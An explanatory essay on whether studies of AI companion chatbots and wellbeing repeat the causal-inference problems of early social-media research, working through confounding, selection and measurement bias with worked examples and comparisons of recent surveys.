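# Will studies of AI companion chatbots and wellbeing repeat the causal problems of early social-media research?

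## Why a link between use and wellbeing may not be an effect

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational AI product that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company, so most of the research questions concern companionship use, which means using any chatbot for company or emotional support. In November 2026, the polling firm Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

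The companion users in that survey were lonelier than the others. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers said they could not determine whether loneliness leads young people to use AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether some other circumstance explains the link.

Earlier studies of social networking sites (SNSs) such as Facebook, where people interact with other people, found many correlations between use and unhappiness, and some between use and happiness. Few could establish whether use made people unhappy or unhappy people used the sites more. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that use is correlated with unmeasured causes of wellbeing, so the association between use and wellbeing does not equal the effect of use. *Online networks and subjective well-being* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2014) says that the results conflicted and that earlier work had dealt with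 the problem only to a limited extent.

### How researchers measure wellbeing and loneliness

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own rating of their life or feelings. The most common measure is a single question. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises statistical offices, recommends this wording: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The phrase "these days" is deliberately vague so that people give a considered judgement rather than report a passing mood. Statistical offices report the average score and the share of people who answer 4 or below, which they class as low life satisfaction.

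Averages on this kind of question vary little. In the Italian data from 2010 and 2011 that Sabatini and Sarracino used, regional averages for satisfaction ranged only from 6.85 to 7.76. A shift of a few tenths of a point therefore matters, and a bias of the same size is enough to invalidate a study's findings.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Measuring loneliness* (2018), treats loneliness as an unwelcome feeling that comes from a mismatch between the relationships people have and those they want, which is different from being alone. The usual short measure comes from *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004), which adapted three items from the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale for telephone interviews. Respondents say how often they feel short of companionship, left out, or cut off from other people. "Hardly ever" scores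 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. In a sample of 229 people in Chicago, the short version correlated at 0.82 with the long one. It is often called the three-item UCLA scale, though ONS added a notice in 2025 that this is not its official title.

None of the three questions uses the word "lonely". Some people, perhaps especially older men, are reluctant to admit to loneliness, and ONS recommends asking the three indirect questions before a direct one ("How often do you feel lonely?"). Chatbot studies vary in whether they ask directly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, measures loneliness with the single statement "I feel lonely". Anyone comparing two studies of loneliness should check which kind of question each used.

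Researchers compare results across scales by converting them into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out scores are in a population. Among the 2,182 older Americans whom Hughes and colleagues surveyed, the mean loneliness score was 3.89 and the SD was 1.34. An effect of 0.15 SD on that scale is therefore 0.2 points, the average change if one respondent in five moved one answer by one step. The mean is also less than a point above the lowest possible score, 3. Many respondents already score 3, so they couldn't report feeling less lonely even if a chatbot helped them. Researchers often divide respondents into lonely and not lonely instead. *Oral health-related quality of life and loneliness among older adults*, a study of older people in England, counts a score of 6 or more as lonely.

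### Four ways the association can mislead

The most familiar alternative explanation is reverse causation, in which wellbeing affects use. On social media, both happiness and unhappiness can increase use. Sabatini and Sarracino give the example of newly married couples, who are happy and upload their wedding pictures to Facebook, and of divorced people, who tend to report low happiness and may go online to look for a new partner. The first pattern makes Facebook look beneficial and the second makes it look harmful, even though Facebook hasn't changed anyone's happiness in either case. With companion chatbots, the obvious bias is toward making them look harmful, because people may open Replika when they have nobody to talk to. It is harder to think of a reason why being happy would lead someone to use a chatbot more.

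Omitted variables are unmeasured causes of wellbeing that are also correlated with use. Sabatini and Sarracino point out that outgoing and open-minded people may be both happier and more inclined to join a social network. Their survey also had no measure of depressive symptoms or of how supportive a person's friends were. For chatbots, the size of someone's offline circle is a good candidate. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which users with smaller offline networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing. Having few friends could explain both the companionship use and the lower wellbeing, but a researcher who asked only about chatbots and life satisfaction could not detect this.

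Another problem is error in measuring use. Sabatini and Sarracino knew only whether a respondent took part in sites such as Facebook and Twitter, so someone who looked in once a month counted the same as someone who used them constantly. In the first wave of the Character.AI study, *Living with AI Companions*, participants picked one primary use from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. Because people often had several purposes, participants rated each one separately in the second wave. This was a sensible change, but a user who came for both entertainment and companionship could count as an entertainment user in the first wave and score high on companionship in the second without having changed.

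Definitions matter as much as wording. A survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults online have significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots, and that a third of those people consider the bot a friend. A researcher could therefore classify 27% of these adults as companionship users by counting everyone who has such interactions, or about 9% by counting only those who consider the bot a friend.

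Random error in self-reported use pulls the association towards zero. If reported use correlates at 0.8 with real use, a true association of −0.10 SD will show up as −0.08. Error that depends on wellbeing could bias the association in either direction, because lonely people might remember every conversation with the chatbot, or feel embarrassed and report half of them.

Finally, selection into the sample, meaning who answers the questions, can distort the link. Much of the early Facebook research drew on American undergraduates. Sabatini and Sarracino suspect that this is why several of those studies linked Facebook use with more trust in other people, while their own national sample linked it with less, because a student who hears "most people" may be thinking of other students. A survey of current Character.AI users misses everybody who tried the product and gave it up. The remaining users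 will look better than they should if the people it made miserable have left, and worse if the people it helped have left because they no longer need it. The survey cannot show which has happened, because it has no data on the people who left.

### The size of the bias

For omitted variables the bias has a simple formula. Let use, wellbeing and loneliness before use began all be standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and suppose that the truth is

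wellbeing = *b* × use + *g* × prior loneliness + noise

Here *b* is the effect of use, which the researcher wants to estimate, and *g* is the effect of earlier loneliness on current wellbeing, which is presumably negative. The correlation between use and earlier loneliness is *r*. The noise is everything else that affects wellbeing, and we assume it is unrelated to use.

Now suppose the researcher has no measure of prior loneliness and regresses wellbeing on use alone. With standardised variables the slope of that regression is the average, across people, of use multiplied by wellbeing. So multiply each term on the right of the equation by use and take averages:

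- *b* × use × use averages to *b*, because the square of a standardised variable averages 1.
- *g* × prior loneliness × use averages to *g* × *r*, because the average product of two standardised variables is their correlation.
- Noise × use averages to zero.

The regression therefore estimates *b* + *g* × *r*. The bias is *g* × *r*, which is zero only if prior loneliness doesn't affect wellbeing or isn't correlated with use.

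| What is going on | *b* | *g* | *r* | What the survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does nothing; lonely people use it more | 0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
| The chatbot helps a little; lonely people use it more | +0.05 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.10 |
| The chatbot helps a good deal; lonely people use it more | +0.15 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 |
| The network does nothing; sociable people join it | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
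| The network harms a little; sociable people join it | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.10 |

In the first row of the survey, heavier users are worse off by 0.15 SD, though use has no effect. In the second, the chatbot is mildly good for people but looks harmful in the survey. The association would turn positive only if the benefit exceeded 0.15 SD. In the last two rows the bias is reversed, because a network that attracts people with full social lives looks better for them than it is. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who takes up the product, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for lonely chatbot users and early Facebook users.

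These numbers are illustrative but not unreasonable. Hughes and colleagues found that loneliness correlated at 0.48 with depressive symptoms and 0.44 with feelings of stress. They also cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's loneliness scores a year apart, so someone who was lonely before downloading Replika is likely to be lonely afterwards for reasons unrelated to the app. But the correlations with depressive symptoms and stress come from measures taken at the same time, and the effect of last year's loneliness on this year's life satisfaction is probably weaker than −0.5. If *g* is −0.25, the bias halves to −0.075, which would still be enough to hide a real benefit of 0.05.

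The formula also gives the correlation between use and prior loneliness that would fully explain an observed association. If the association in a survey is −0.10 and *g* is −0.5, that correlation is just 0.2. When several omitted causes matter, their contributions add up, and some may cancel, but the researcher sees only the sum. For instance, if young people use chatbots more and are also more satisfied, leaving out age pushes the estimate up while leaving out loneliness pushes it down.

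### Why a bigger survey does not help

A larger sample reduces chance error. The bias is a different matter, because *g* × *r* does not contain the number of respondents.

A large sample can make things worse in one respect. In the first row of the table, use has no effect, but the survey shows −0.15. With 100 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.05. It includes the true effect of zero, and a careful researcher would report that the study was inconclusive. With 16,000 respondents, the size of Gallup's survey, the interval shrinks to about −0.165 to −0.135. The result is now highly significant, and the interval excludes the true effect. Large representative samples are still worth having because they avoid the narrow student samples that were a problem in the Facebook literature, but they don't correct for the reasons some people use chatbots and others don't.

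### Controlling for loneliness

Researchers can measure loneliness and include it in the regression. This is a good idea if they measure it before the person begins using chatbots. If the simple equation above also holds, the regression then recovers *b* exactly.

In practice it recovers *b* only approximately, because short scales are noisy. The three-item scale had a reliability of 0.72 (1 would mean no random error) in the survey by Hughes and colleagues. With that much noise in the control, about −0.045 of the original bias of −0.15 remains. This is a large reduction, but the remaining bias would still cancel nearly all of a true benefit of 0.05.

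The more serious difficulty is that a survey given only once measures people's loneliness after months or years of chatbot use, and that loneliness may be partly a result of the use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites work suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. Changing loneliness, in either direction, is one of the main ways a chatbot could affect wellbeing, so a study that holds loneliness constant leaves that part of the effect out of its estimate.

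Suppose that one SD more use lowers current loneliness by 0.2 SD, that each additional SD of current loneliness lowers wellbeing by 0.5 SD, and that use has no other effect. Then one SD more use raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD (−0.2 × −0.5). If a researcher controls for current loneliness, the coefficient on use falls to zero, and the researcher wrongly concludes that chatbots make no difference. If use raised loneliness by the same amount, the same control would hide a harm of 0.10 SD.

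Controlling for current loneliness can also introduce bias. Suppose two people both score 6 on a loneliness scale today. One talks to a chatbot every evening, and without it she would score 7. The other scores 6 without using one. Whatever made the first woman lonelier to begin with, perhaps a bereavement, probably lowers her life satisfaction in other ways too. She would therefore appear less satisfied than the other person at the same level of loneliness, even though the chatbot has only helped her.

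Sabatini and Sarracino's study of social networking sites illustrates the timing problem. Their basic regressions held constant how often people met their friends and whether they trusted others, and found a weak negative association between using the sites and life satisfaction. Later in the paper, they fitted a model of several relationships at once, which treated meeting friends and trust as consequences of use. In that model, use raised the frequency of meeting friends by about 8% and lowered trust by nearly 3%. If the second model is right, the basic regressions left out one benefit of use and one harm, and their coefficient on use captured only the rest of the association. Sabatini and Sarracino did not rest their causal claim on those regressions. They also used differences in broadband coverage as an instrument, meaning something that shifts use but is otherwise unrelated to wellbeing.

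So the useful control is loneliness before use began, which a one-off survey usually does not measure. Researchers can ask people to recall it. The OECD's longer set of questions includes one about how satisfied respondents were with their lives a year ago, and a similar question about loneliness would give a rough baseline. But people who are miserable now may remember last year as worse than it was, or as better by contrast. And for anyone who took up Replika three years ago, a question about last year would measure loneliness after use began.

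## Surveys taken at one point in time

A cross-sectional survey measures use and wellbeing at a single point in time. It is the cheapest design and usually the first one used. Social media researchers relied on it for years, and many of the published figures on companion chatbots now come from such surveys.

### How strong was the link for social media?

Researchers who use large public surveys of teenagers must choose which questions to analyze and which variables to hold constant. One dataset may include two dozen questions that could measure wellbeing and several about screens. Each combination of choices gives a slightly different regression, and readers usually see only a few of them. These choices allowed teams using the same surveys to reach different conclusions.

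In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to avoid choosing a single analysis by using specification-curve analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options for each analytic decision, runs a regression for every combination, and sorts the coefficients from most negative to most positive. The resulting curve shows how much the answer depends on those decisions. The researcher then repeats this on simulated data in which use and wellbeing are unrelated, to check whether chance alone would produce the same curve.

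Orben and Przybylski applied this method to three surveys with 355,358 respondents in total. There were 40,966 possible regressions for Monitoring the Future and 372 for the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, both from the United States. There were 603,979,752 for Britain's Millennium Cohort Study, because wellbeing could be the average of any subset of the 24 questions teenagers answered or of the 25 their parents answered. That gives (2²⁴ − 1) + (2²⁵ − 1), or about 50 million, ways to measure wellbeing, and each can be paired with any of six measures of technology use, with or without control variables. Orben and Przybylski ran about 20,000 of the British regressions.

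The median association between technology use and wellbeing was −0.035 SD in the Youth Risk survey, −0.032 in the British one and −0.005 in Monitoring the Future. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other variables for comparison. Wearing glasses had a more negative association with wellbeing than technology use did in the British data, and regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association in the American data.

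Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that a small share of variance can go with a large difference in risk, which is true. Suppose that 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet the correlation is only about 0.10, and heavy use "explains" less than 1% of the variance.

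They also objected that the 2019 paper grouped television and video games with social media as "digital technology" and put boys and girls in the same regressions, although the link was stronger for social media and for girls. In a reanalysis published in 2022, Twenge, Haidt and two co-authors ran separate specification curves by type of screen and by sex, and left out control variables that screen use might itself affect. For girls' social media use, the median associations ranged from about −0.1 to a little over −0.2 SD.

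The critics seem right on this point. The median of a specification curve weights every regression equally, so a decision with many variants counts for more, and an average over television, games and Instagram is of little use to a parent concerned about Instagram. But a larger association is not better evidence of an effect, because all of these regressions use the same answers from the same teenagers. If unhappy girls spend more time on Instagram, that biases every estimate on the curve, and running 20,000 regressions does not remove the bias.

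### What people report and what they do

Both sides also relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons between people's reports of their digital media use and the use their devices or accounts recorded. The two correlated at only 0.38. Scores on questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about experiences such as loss of control, correlated with recorded use at only about 0.25.

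If the error in reported hours is random, a correlation of 0.38 between reported and actual hours would shrink a true association of −0.10 SD to −0.04, which is about what Orben and Przybylski found. The true association could therefore be more than twice as large as their estimate. But if depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their hours, the estimate could be too large.

Researchers studying companion chatbots need to know what people use them for as well as how much, and screen-time logs do not record purpose. The best evidence on this comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with user-made characters. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and all had used Character.AI for more than a month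 and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

The researchers measured companionship use in three ways. When participants picked one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in a few keywords, 51.0% used a word such as "friend" or "partner". Among people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship.

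The last figure counts donors with at least one companionship conversation, and donors gave about 20 sessions each on average. If each of 20 sessions had a one-in-eight chance of counting as companionship, 93% of donors would have at least one. Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had such a conversation. The two percentages cannot both be right, because even if every donor who did name companionship had one, the total would be at most about 54%. The higher figure fits the rest of the paper better. Among donors who said they came mainly for entertainment, about 80% had conversations involving emotional support.

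The software may also have counted role-play as emotional support. In one example of "emotional and social support" from the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict. The user could be in distress, but the request sounds a lot like part of a fantasy story. Human annotators mostly agreed with the software about what a session contained, but they could not tell whether the user was playing or meant it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that role-play can produce companion-like talk without any lasting relationship. The logs therefore correct one problem with the survey question but share some of its uncertainty.

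This sort of misclassification apparently did not dilute the link between companionship and wellbeing. By subtraction, about 82% of those who named companionship as their main use also described the chatbot in companionship terms, compared with 47% of the others. People who used those terms scored 0.32 points lower on wellbeing. If that difference alone explained the link, people who named companionship as their main use would score about 0.32 × (0.82 − 0.47), or 0.11 points, lower than the others. The actual gap was 0.48. So people who choose "companionship" from a list are an unusual group, and their answer is more than an inaccurate measure of companionship use. Perhaps they have fewer alternatives, or are more willing than others to admit what they use the chatbot for.

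### Surveys in which users are worse off

The wellbeing score in the Character.AI survey was the average of six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The paper describes its coefficients as standardised, but the intercept is 4.57, so the outcome must be in the scale's original points. The width of the confidence interval implies an SD of about 1.3 points, so the 0.48-point gap between people who named companionship and other Character.AI users is roughly 0.36 SD. That is large compared with anything Orben and Przybylski found.

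The same regressions contain a result with the opposite sign. People who used the chatbots more intensively had *higher* wellbeing, by 0.27 points for each SD of intensity. Zhang and colleagues adapted their intensity scale from one for Facebook, and only two of its seven questions concern amounts (daily time spent using chatbots and the number of chatbots a person feels comfortable confiding in). The others include whether the person is proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. The scale therefore partly measures enthusiasm, and people who are enthusiastic about one thing may rate other things highly too. In the smaller group with donated chats, the link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared (−0.08, confidence interval −0.27 to 0.12).

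Holding intensity constant also affects the companionship result. In a regression that replaced intensity with the size of people's offline networks, the gap for those who named companionship was 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. Offline network size had a much larger coefficient, at 0.49 points per SD. Which gap is the better estimate is hard to tell, because friends are an obvious omitted variable, but talking to chatbots could also reduce the number of friends people have.

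In the donated chats, people with a larger share of companionship sessions also reported lower wellbeing (−0.27). But *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that people with lower wellbeing and people who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to donate their histories. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, while its table shows them as less intensive. The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which first predicts who will donate and then uses that prediction to adjust the wellbeing regression. This correction is most convincing when the model includes a variable that affects donation but not wellbeing. Here every predictor of donation, such as age and relationship status, also appears in the wellbeing regression, so the correction depends on assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

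*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much bigger survey, which covered AI use in general. It included answers from 20,847 people recruited by a commercial panel company in April and May 2025. State quotas and weights brought the sample into line with the national population. Respondents completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Doctors usually treat a score of 10 as the threshold for referral. The PHQ-9 measures symptoms rather than life satisfaction, though the two overlap.

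About 10% of respondents used AI every day. After adjustment for demographic differences, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points (0.16 SD) higher on the depression scale than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so the link was no stronger among the most frequent users. In raw percentages, 32.0% of daily users reached the referral threshold, compared with 25.9% of the others. Adding social media use to the regression made no difference.

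Daily users were also richer and better educated than other respondents, and both traits usually go with less depression. So at least some of the observed selection into general AI use runs in the opposite direction from lonely people choosing Replika. Daily users were younger and more often lived in cities, and the survey had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

Perlis and colleagues also asked what people used AI for. Personal use was associated with scores 0.31 points higher on the depression scale, while use for work and for school had no significant association. The result for work use doesn't rule out that AI use is only a marker for spending too long at a computer. If it were, work use should show the link too, but people who use AI for work mostly have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed. The regression adjusted for income and education but not for employment,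 so the benefits of having a job could mask any harmful effect of using AI at work. The contrast between personal and work use also rests on a small association, since 0.31 points is under 0.05 SD.

Another difficulty is that "personal use" is so broad that it would include both planning dinner and telling a chatbot about a divorce. In a commentary on the survey, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, Lee (2026) separates practical tasks, advice about personal problems, and companionship. Lee predicts that companionship will have the strongest link with depression and loneliness, especially where it replaces human contact. He also points out that distressed people may turn to AI because it is always available and undemanding, in which case his prediction would hold even if chatbots did no harm.

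The link with depression appeared among people aged 25 to 64 and was not significant among those aged 18 to 24 or over 65. This is surprising because much of the public worry concerns the young, but the sample had only 214 daily users under 25, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Perlis and colleagues later attempted an emulated trial, which analyses observational data as if people had been assigned to use AI or not.

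Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, found little relationship between chatbot use and loneliness. They used a paid survey site to recruit 404 adults who used a companion chatbot at least weekly, most often Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. Loneliness, measured on an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, had a correlation of 0.10 with session length, which was barely significant, and 0.05 with session frequency, which was not significant. After the researchers added controls, the coefficient on session length fell to 0.06 SD and was no longer significant. They concluded that usage does not directly predict loneliness.

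"Directly" matters because the controls included problematic use of chatbots and the size of people's social networks. Long sessions might affect both, so the estimate may leave out part of any harm. The researchers' mediation analysis found a small but significant indirect link through problematic use (0.018 SD). With a standard error of 0.039, the direct coefficient is compatible with anything from about −0.02 to 0.14 SD, a range that would include most of the associations in the social media dispute. Few people in the sample used chatbots heavily, and 78% had sessions shorter than half an hour.

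The same researchers sorted users into seven types. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had high use and below-average loneliness, while "lonely moderate users", 14%, had average use and were very lonely. The paper describes these as similar patterns of use leading to different outcomes, but loneliness was one of the ways the types differed, and no one had measured it before the use began. The types were also not well separated. The average silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the next nearest one, was slightly below zero, meaning that people were on average no closer to their own type than to a neighbouring one.

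### Surveys in which users are better off

In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. They recruited through six community health centres and the surrounding neighbourhoods, and respondents filled in paper questionnaires with an assistant present. They classed 168 respondents as companionship users, meaning people who had used AI in the past three months for company, to share daily experiences, to express feelings or to get reassurance. The other 259 either used no conversational AI or used it only for practical tasks.

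Companionship users scored 1.175 points lower than the others on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, after adjustment for education, income, health, household, bereavement and confidence with smartphones. The standard deviation was 1.67, so users were 0.70 standard deviations less lonely. This difference is about twice the size of the Character.AI gap and in the opposite direction.

It is hard to believe that the chatbots caused all of this difference, but also hard to attribute it all to selection. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of roughly 0.73 between loneliness scores a year apart. If the chatbots did nothing and earlier loneliness were the whole explanation, users would have had to be nearly a full SD less lonely than comparable non-users a year before. Several smaller differences between the groups could also combine to produce the same result. Before adjustment, 31%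 of non-users had only primary education, compared with 18% of users. Older people who take up a new app may also be more curious and energetic, or have a grandchild who installs it for them, and Chen and colleagues say that their adjustments do not make the two groups exchangeable.

Among the 168 users, however, the sign reversed. Each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on AI was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, holding frequency of use constant. The scale measures whether people rely on AI to calm down when upset and struggle to manage their emotions without it. People who are upset more often have more occasion to agree with such statements. Still, either half of the paper read alone would give the opposite impression of companion chatbots from the other.

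The second positive result comes from a large nationwide internet survey of adults in Japan, which Atsushi Nakagomi and colleagues analysed in *AI companions and subjective well-being* (*Technology in Society*, January 2026). According to a summary from Chiba University (2026), where Nakagomi works, users of AI companions had slightly higher life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose. People who used generative AI for tasks such as summarising and searching showed no clear difference. The link was stronger among lonelier people, and seemed strongest among those with moderate contact with friends.

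| Survey | Who is compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users who name companionship as their main use, and other Character.AI users | Wellbeing (six questions) | About 0.36 SD worse |
| Perlis and colleagues | People who use AI once a day, and people who never use it | Depressive symptoms | 0.16 SD worse |
| Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes | Regular companion chatbot users with longer and shorter sessions | Loneliness | 0.06 SD worse per SD of session length, not significant |
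| Chen and colleagues | People over 60 who use AI for company, and all others | Loneliness | 0.70 SD better |
| Chiba University | AI companion users and other Japanese adults | Life satisfaction, happiness, purpose | Slightly better |

### Why the signs differ

Much of the conflict may come from the choice of comparison group. The Character.AI survey includes only people who use the product, and compares those who come for company with those who come for fun or out of curiosity. The Guangzhou survey compares people who use AI for company with everyone else, including those who have never used it. Suppose that average life satisfaction is 6.5 among people who use no AI, 7.2 among people who use it only for other purposes, and 6.8 among people who use it for company. Companionship users would then score 0.4 lower than other AI users but 0.3 higher than non-users, and both differences could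 exist without chatbots having affected anyone.

This cannot be the whole explanation. The Gallup survey of young people included non-users, and companionship users were still lonelier. The Japanese researchers found nothing special about people who used AI only for tasks, so the middle group in the example does not seem to exist in Japan. Still, the explanation means that the Guangzhou and Character.AI results could both accurately describe their own samples.

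Recruitment has a similar effect, even among studies described as covering companion chatbot users. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes recruited from a general survey site, and companionship made up only about 12% of the reasons people gave for starting. For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) recruited 666 Chinese adults from companion-app communities on the social platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Two-thirds used AI mainly for role-play, a virtual romance, or psychological support, and fewer than 4% mainly for study, work or information. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, an earlier survey of 1,006 students, recruited by email from Replika's own list of users. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and answer up to an hour of questions, which excluded anyone who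 had given up on it early.

Differences in how the surveys measured wellbeing probably also contribute to their different results. The first question on the three-question UCLA scale is how often a person lacks companionship. An older man who talks to Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, every evening may reasonably answer "hardly ever" because he counts Doubao as company. Whether this is a benefit of the chatbot or a quirk of the question depends on how one defines loneliness. This ambiguity does not arise with a depression scale, and it has less effect on the six-question score in the Character.AI survey, which combines loneliness with other things. However, reluctance to admit things to an interviewer should have pushed the Guangzhou result the other way, because people willing to say that they talk to AI for company would presumably also be more willing to say that they are lonely.

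There is little evidence that culture explains why the results differ, though people often cite it because the two positive results come from East Asia and most of the negative ones from the West. In a survey of six European countries reported by PsyPost, users of social chatbots had poorer mental wellbeing in all six. They were lonelier in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, with no significant difference in Finland or Ireland. Because the survey covered only Europe, it can't show whether East Asia differs. Surveys in Japan have found both positive and negative associations. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a study of 3,533 Japanese adults, linked social uses of ChatGPT with lower wellbeing through loneliness when it compared people at one point in time. National culture is very unlikely to explain why two surveys of the same country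 disagree. The difference between a dedicated companion app and ChatGPT is a more likely explanation.

The two samples also differ in age. The Guangzhou respondents averaged 71, while three-quarters of the Character.AI users were 35 or under. A retired widow and a student may use a chatbot for different things, and chatbot users differ from non-users in different ways at each age. Perlis and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and depression in Americans over 65, which is closer to the Guangzhou result than their findings for middle-aged people are. Separating age from culture would require asking old and young people in both places the same questions, with the same definition of use and with non-users included.

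### What these surveys are good for

A cross-sectional survey can establish outright how common something is, provided that its sample represents the population. That is useful when a product is only a few years old, but few of the chatbot surveys meet the condition. Chen and colleagues found that 39% of their older respondents in Guangzhou used AI for company, but they chose health centres partly for their willingness to help, and they state that the sample does not represent the city. The finding that 11.8% of Character.AI users named companionship comes from a sample of paid survey-takers who had stayed on the platform for a month and tried three characters. Perlis and colleagues have the best claim to a national figure, with 54% of American adults never having used AI as of spring 2025, but they cannot calculate a response rate because people opted in to the panel.

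Surveys can also show which patterns of use occur together and which people deserve a closer look, and the cause often matters less for these purposes. In the donated Character.AI chats, Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18.0% of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, and emotional distress in 60.8%. A company has reason to handle those conversations well whether or not its product contributed to the distress. In the same survey, people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in disclosed more to chatbots, which is useful to know when deciding whom to recruit for a trial and what to monitor.

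These surveys cannot separate a chatbot's effect from people's reasons for using it, and comparing subgroups does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively. An interaction of this kind is a difference between two associations, each of which may be biased. It could mean that heavier use does more harm, but the same pattern would appear without any effect if the unhappiest companionship users also chatted the most. The researchers offer both explanations.

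The same problem affects a subgroup result in the Guangzhou survey. Users were 1.61 points less lonely than non-users among people with weak social networks (the lower quartile), and 0.67 points less lonely among people with strong ones (the upper quartile). Chatbots may help most where human company is missing, but selection could also differ between the two groups. A person with few contacts who takes up a new app may be unusually energetic for someone so isolated, while a person with many contacts may simply have heard about it from a friend.

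Such cautions often don't reach the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is the university's news item about the Character.AI survey. The survey measured loneliness only once, as one of six questions in its wellbeing score, so it could not show whether loneliness got worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the link between companionship and wellbeing was stronger among people with few confidants, presumably the vulnerable users in the headline, and found no meaningful difference. In the paper, they say that their data cannot establish causality and call for studies that follow people over time or randomly assign them to use chatbots. The 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* is a step towards the first kind of study.

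## Who takes up companion chatbots, and how they differ from early social-media users

Psychologists who studied the early internet had two rival views of who would benefit from going online, and later researchers applied both to social networking sites. Both could also apply to chatbots, though most of the reasoning behind one of them doesn't hold when there are no other people on the platform.

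### Two hypotheses from the early internet

The "rich get richer" hypothesis holds that people who are already sociable gain most from going online. As *Comparative Study on Relationship Between Inconsistent Online-Offline Social Performance and Self-Efficacy* summarises it, extraverts carry their social habits over to the internet and find more support there. The social compensation hypothesis, or "poor get richer", holds that less sociable people gain most. The reasoning, according to *Development of an Online and Offline Integration Hypothesis for Healthy Internet Use*, is that anonymity and the absence of facial expressions make opening up less risky for anxious people, and that the internet offers support to people who have little elsewhere.

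Each hypothesis combines a claim about who joins with a claim about who benefits, and one can be true without the other. For example, lonely people might be the most eager to join but benefit the least. The bias in a survey (*g* × *r* in the earlier formula) depends on who joins. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a study of older adults, treats both hypotheses as predictions about joining. Lonely people might prefer online contact because they can control its pace, or avoid it because they know fewer people to contact.

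The best-known evidence for "rich get richer" predates Facebook. In the mid-1990s, Carnegie Mellon University's HomeNet project followed 93 Pittsburgh families as they started using the internet at home, and linked internet use to lower wellbeing and less social involvement. A three-year follow-up of 208 participants found that these negative effects had faded (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). For *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Robert Kraut and colleagues also surveyed 406 recent buyers of a computer or television. In this sample, internet use generally went with better outcomes, but it predicted worse ones for introverts and people with little social support.

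This is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. An extravert who spent a lot of time online in 1998 may have done so because she was emailing friends she had just made. Following the same people over time accounts for lasting differences in personality but doesn't rule out this explanation.

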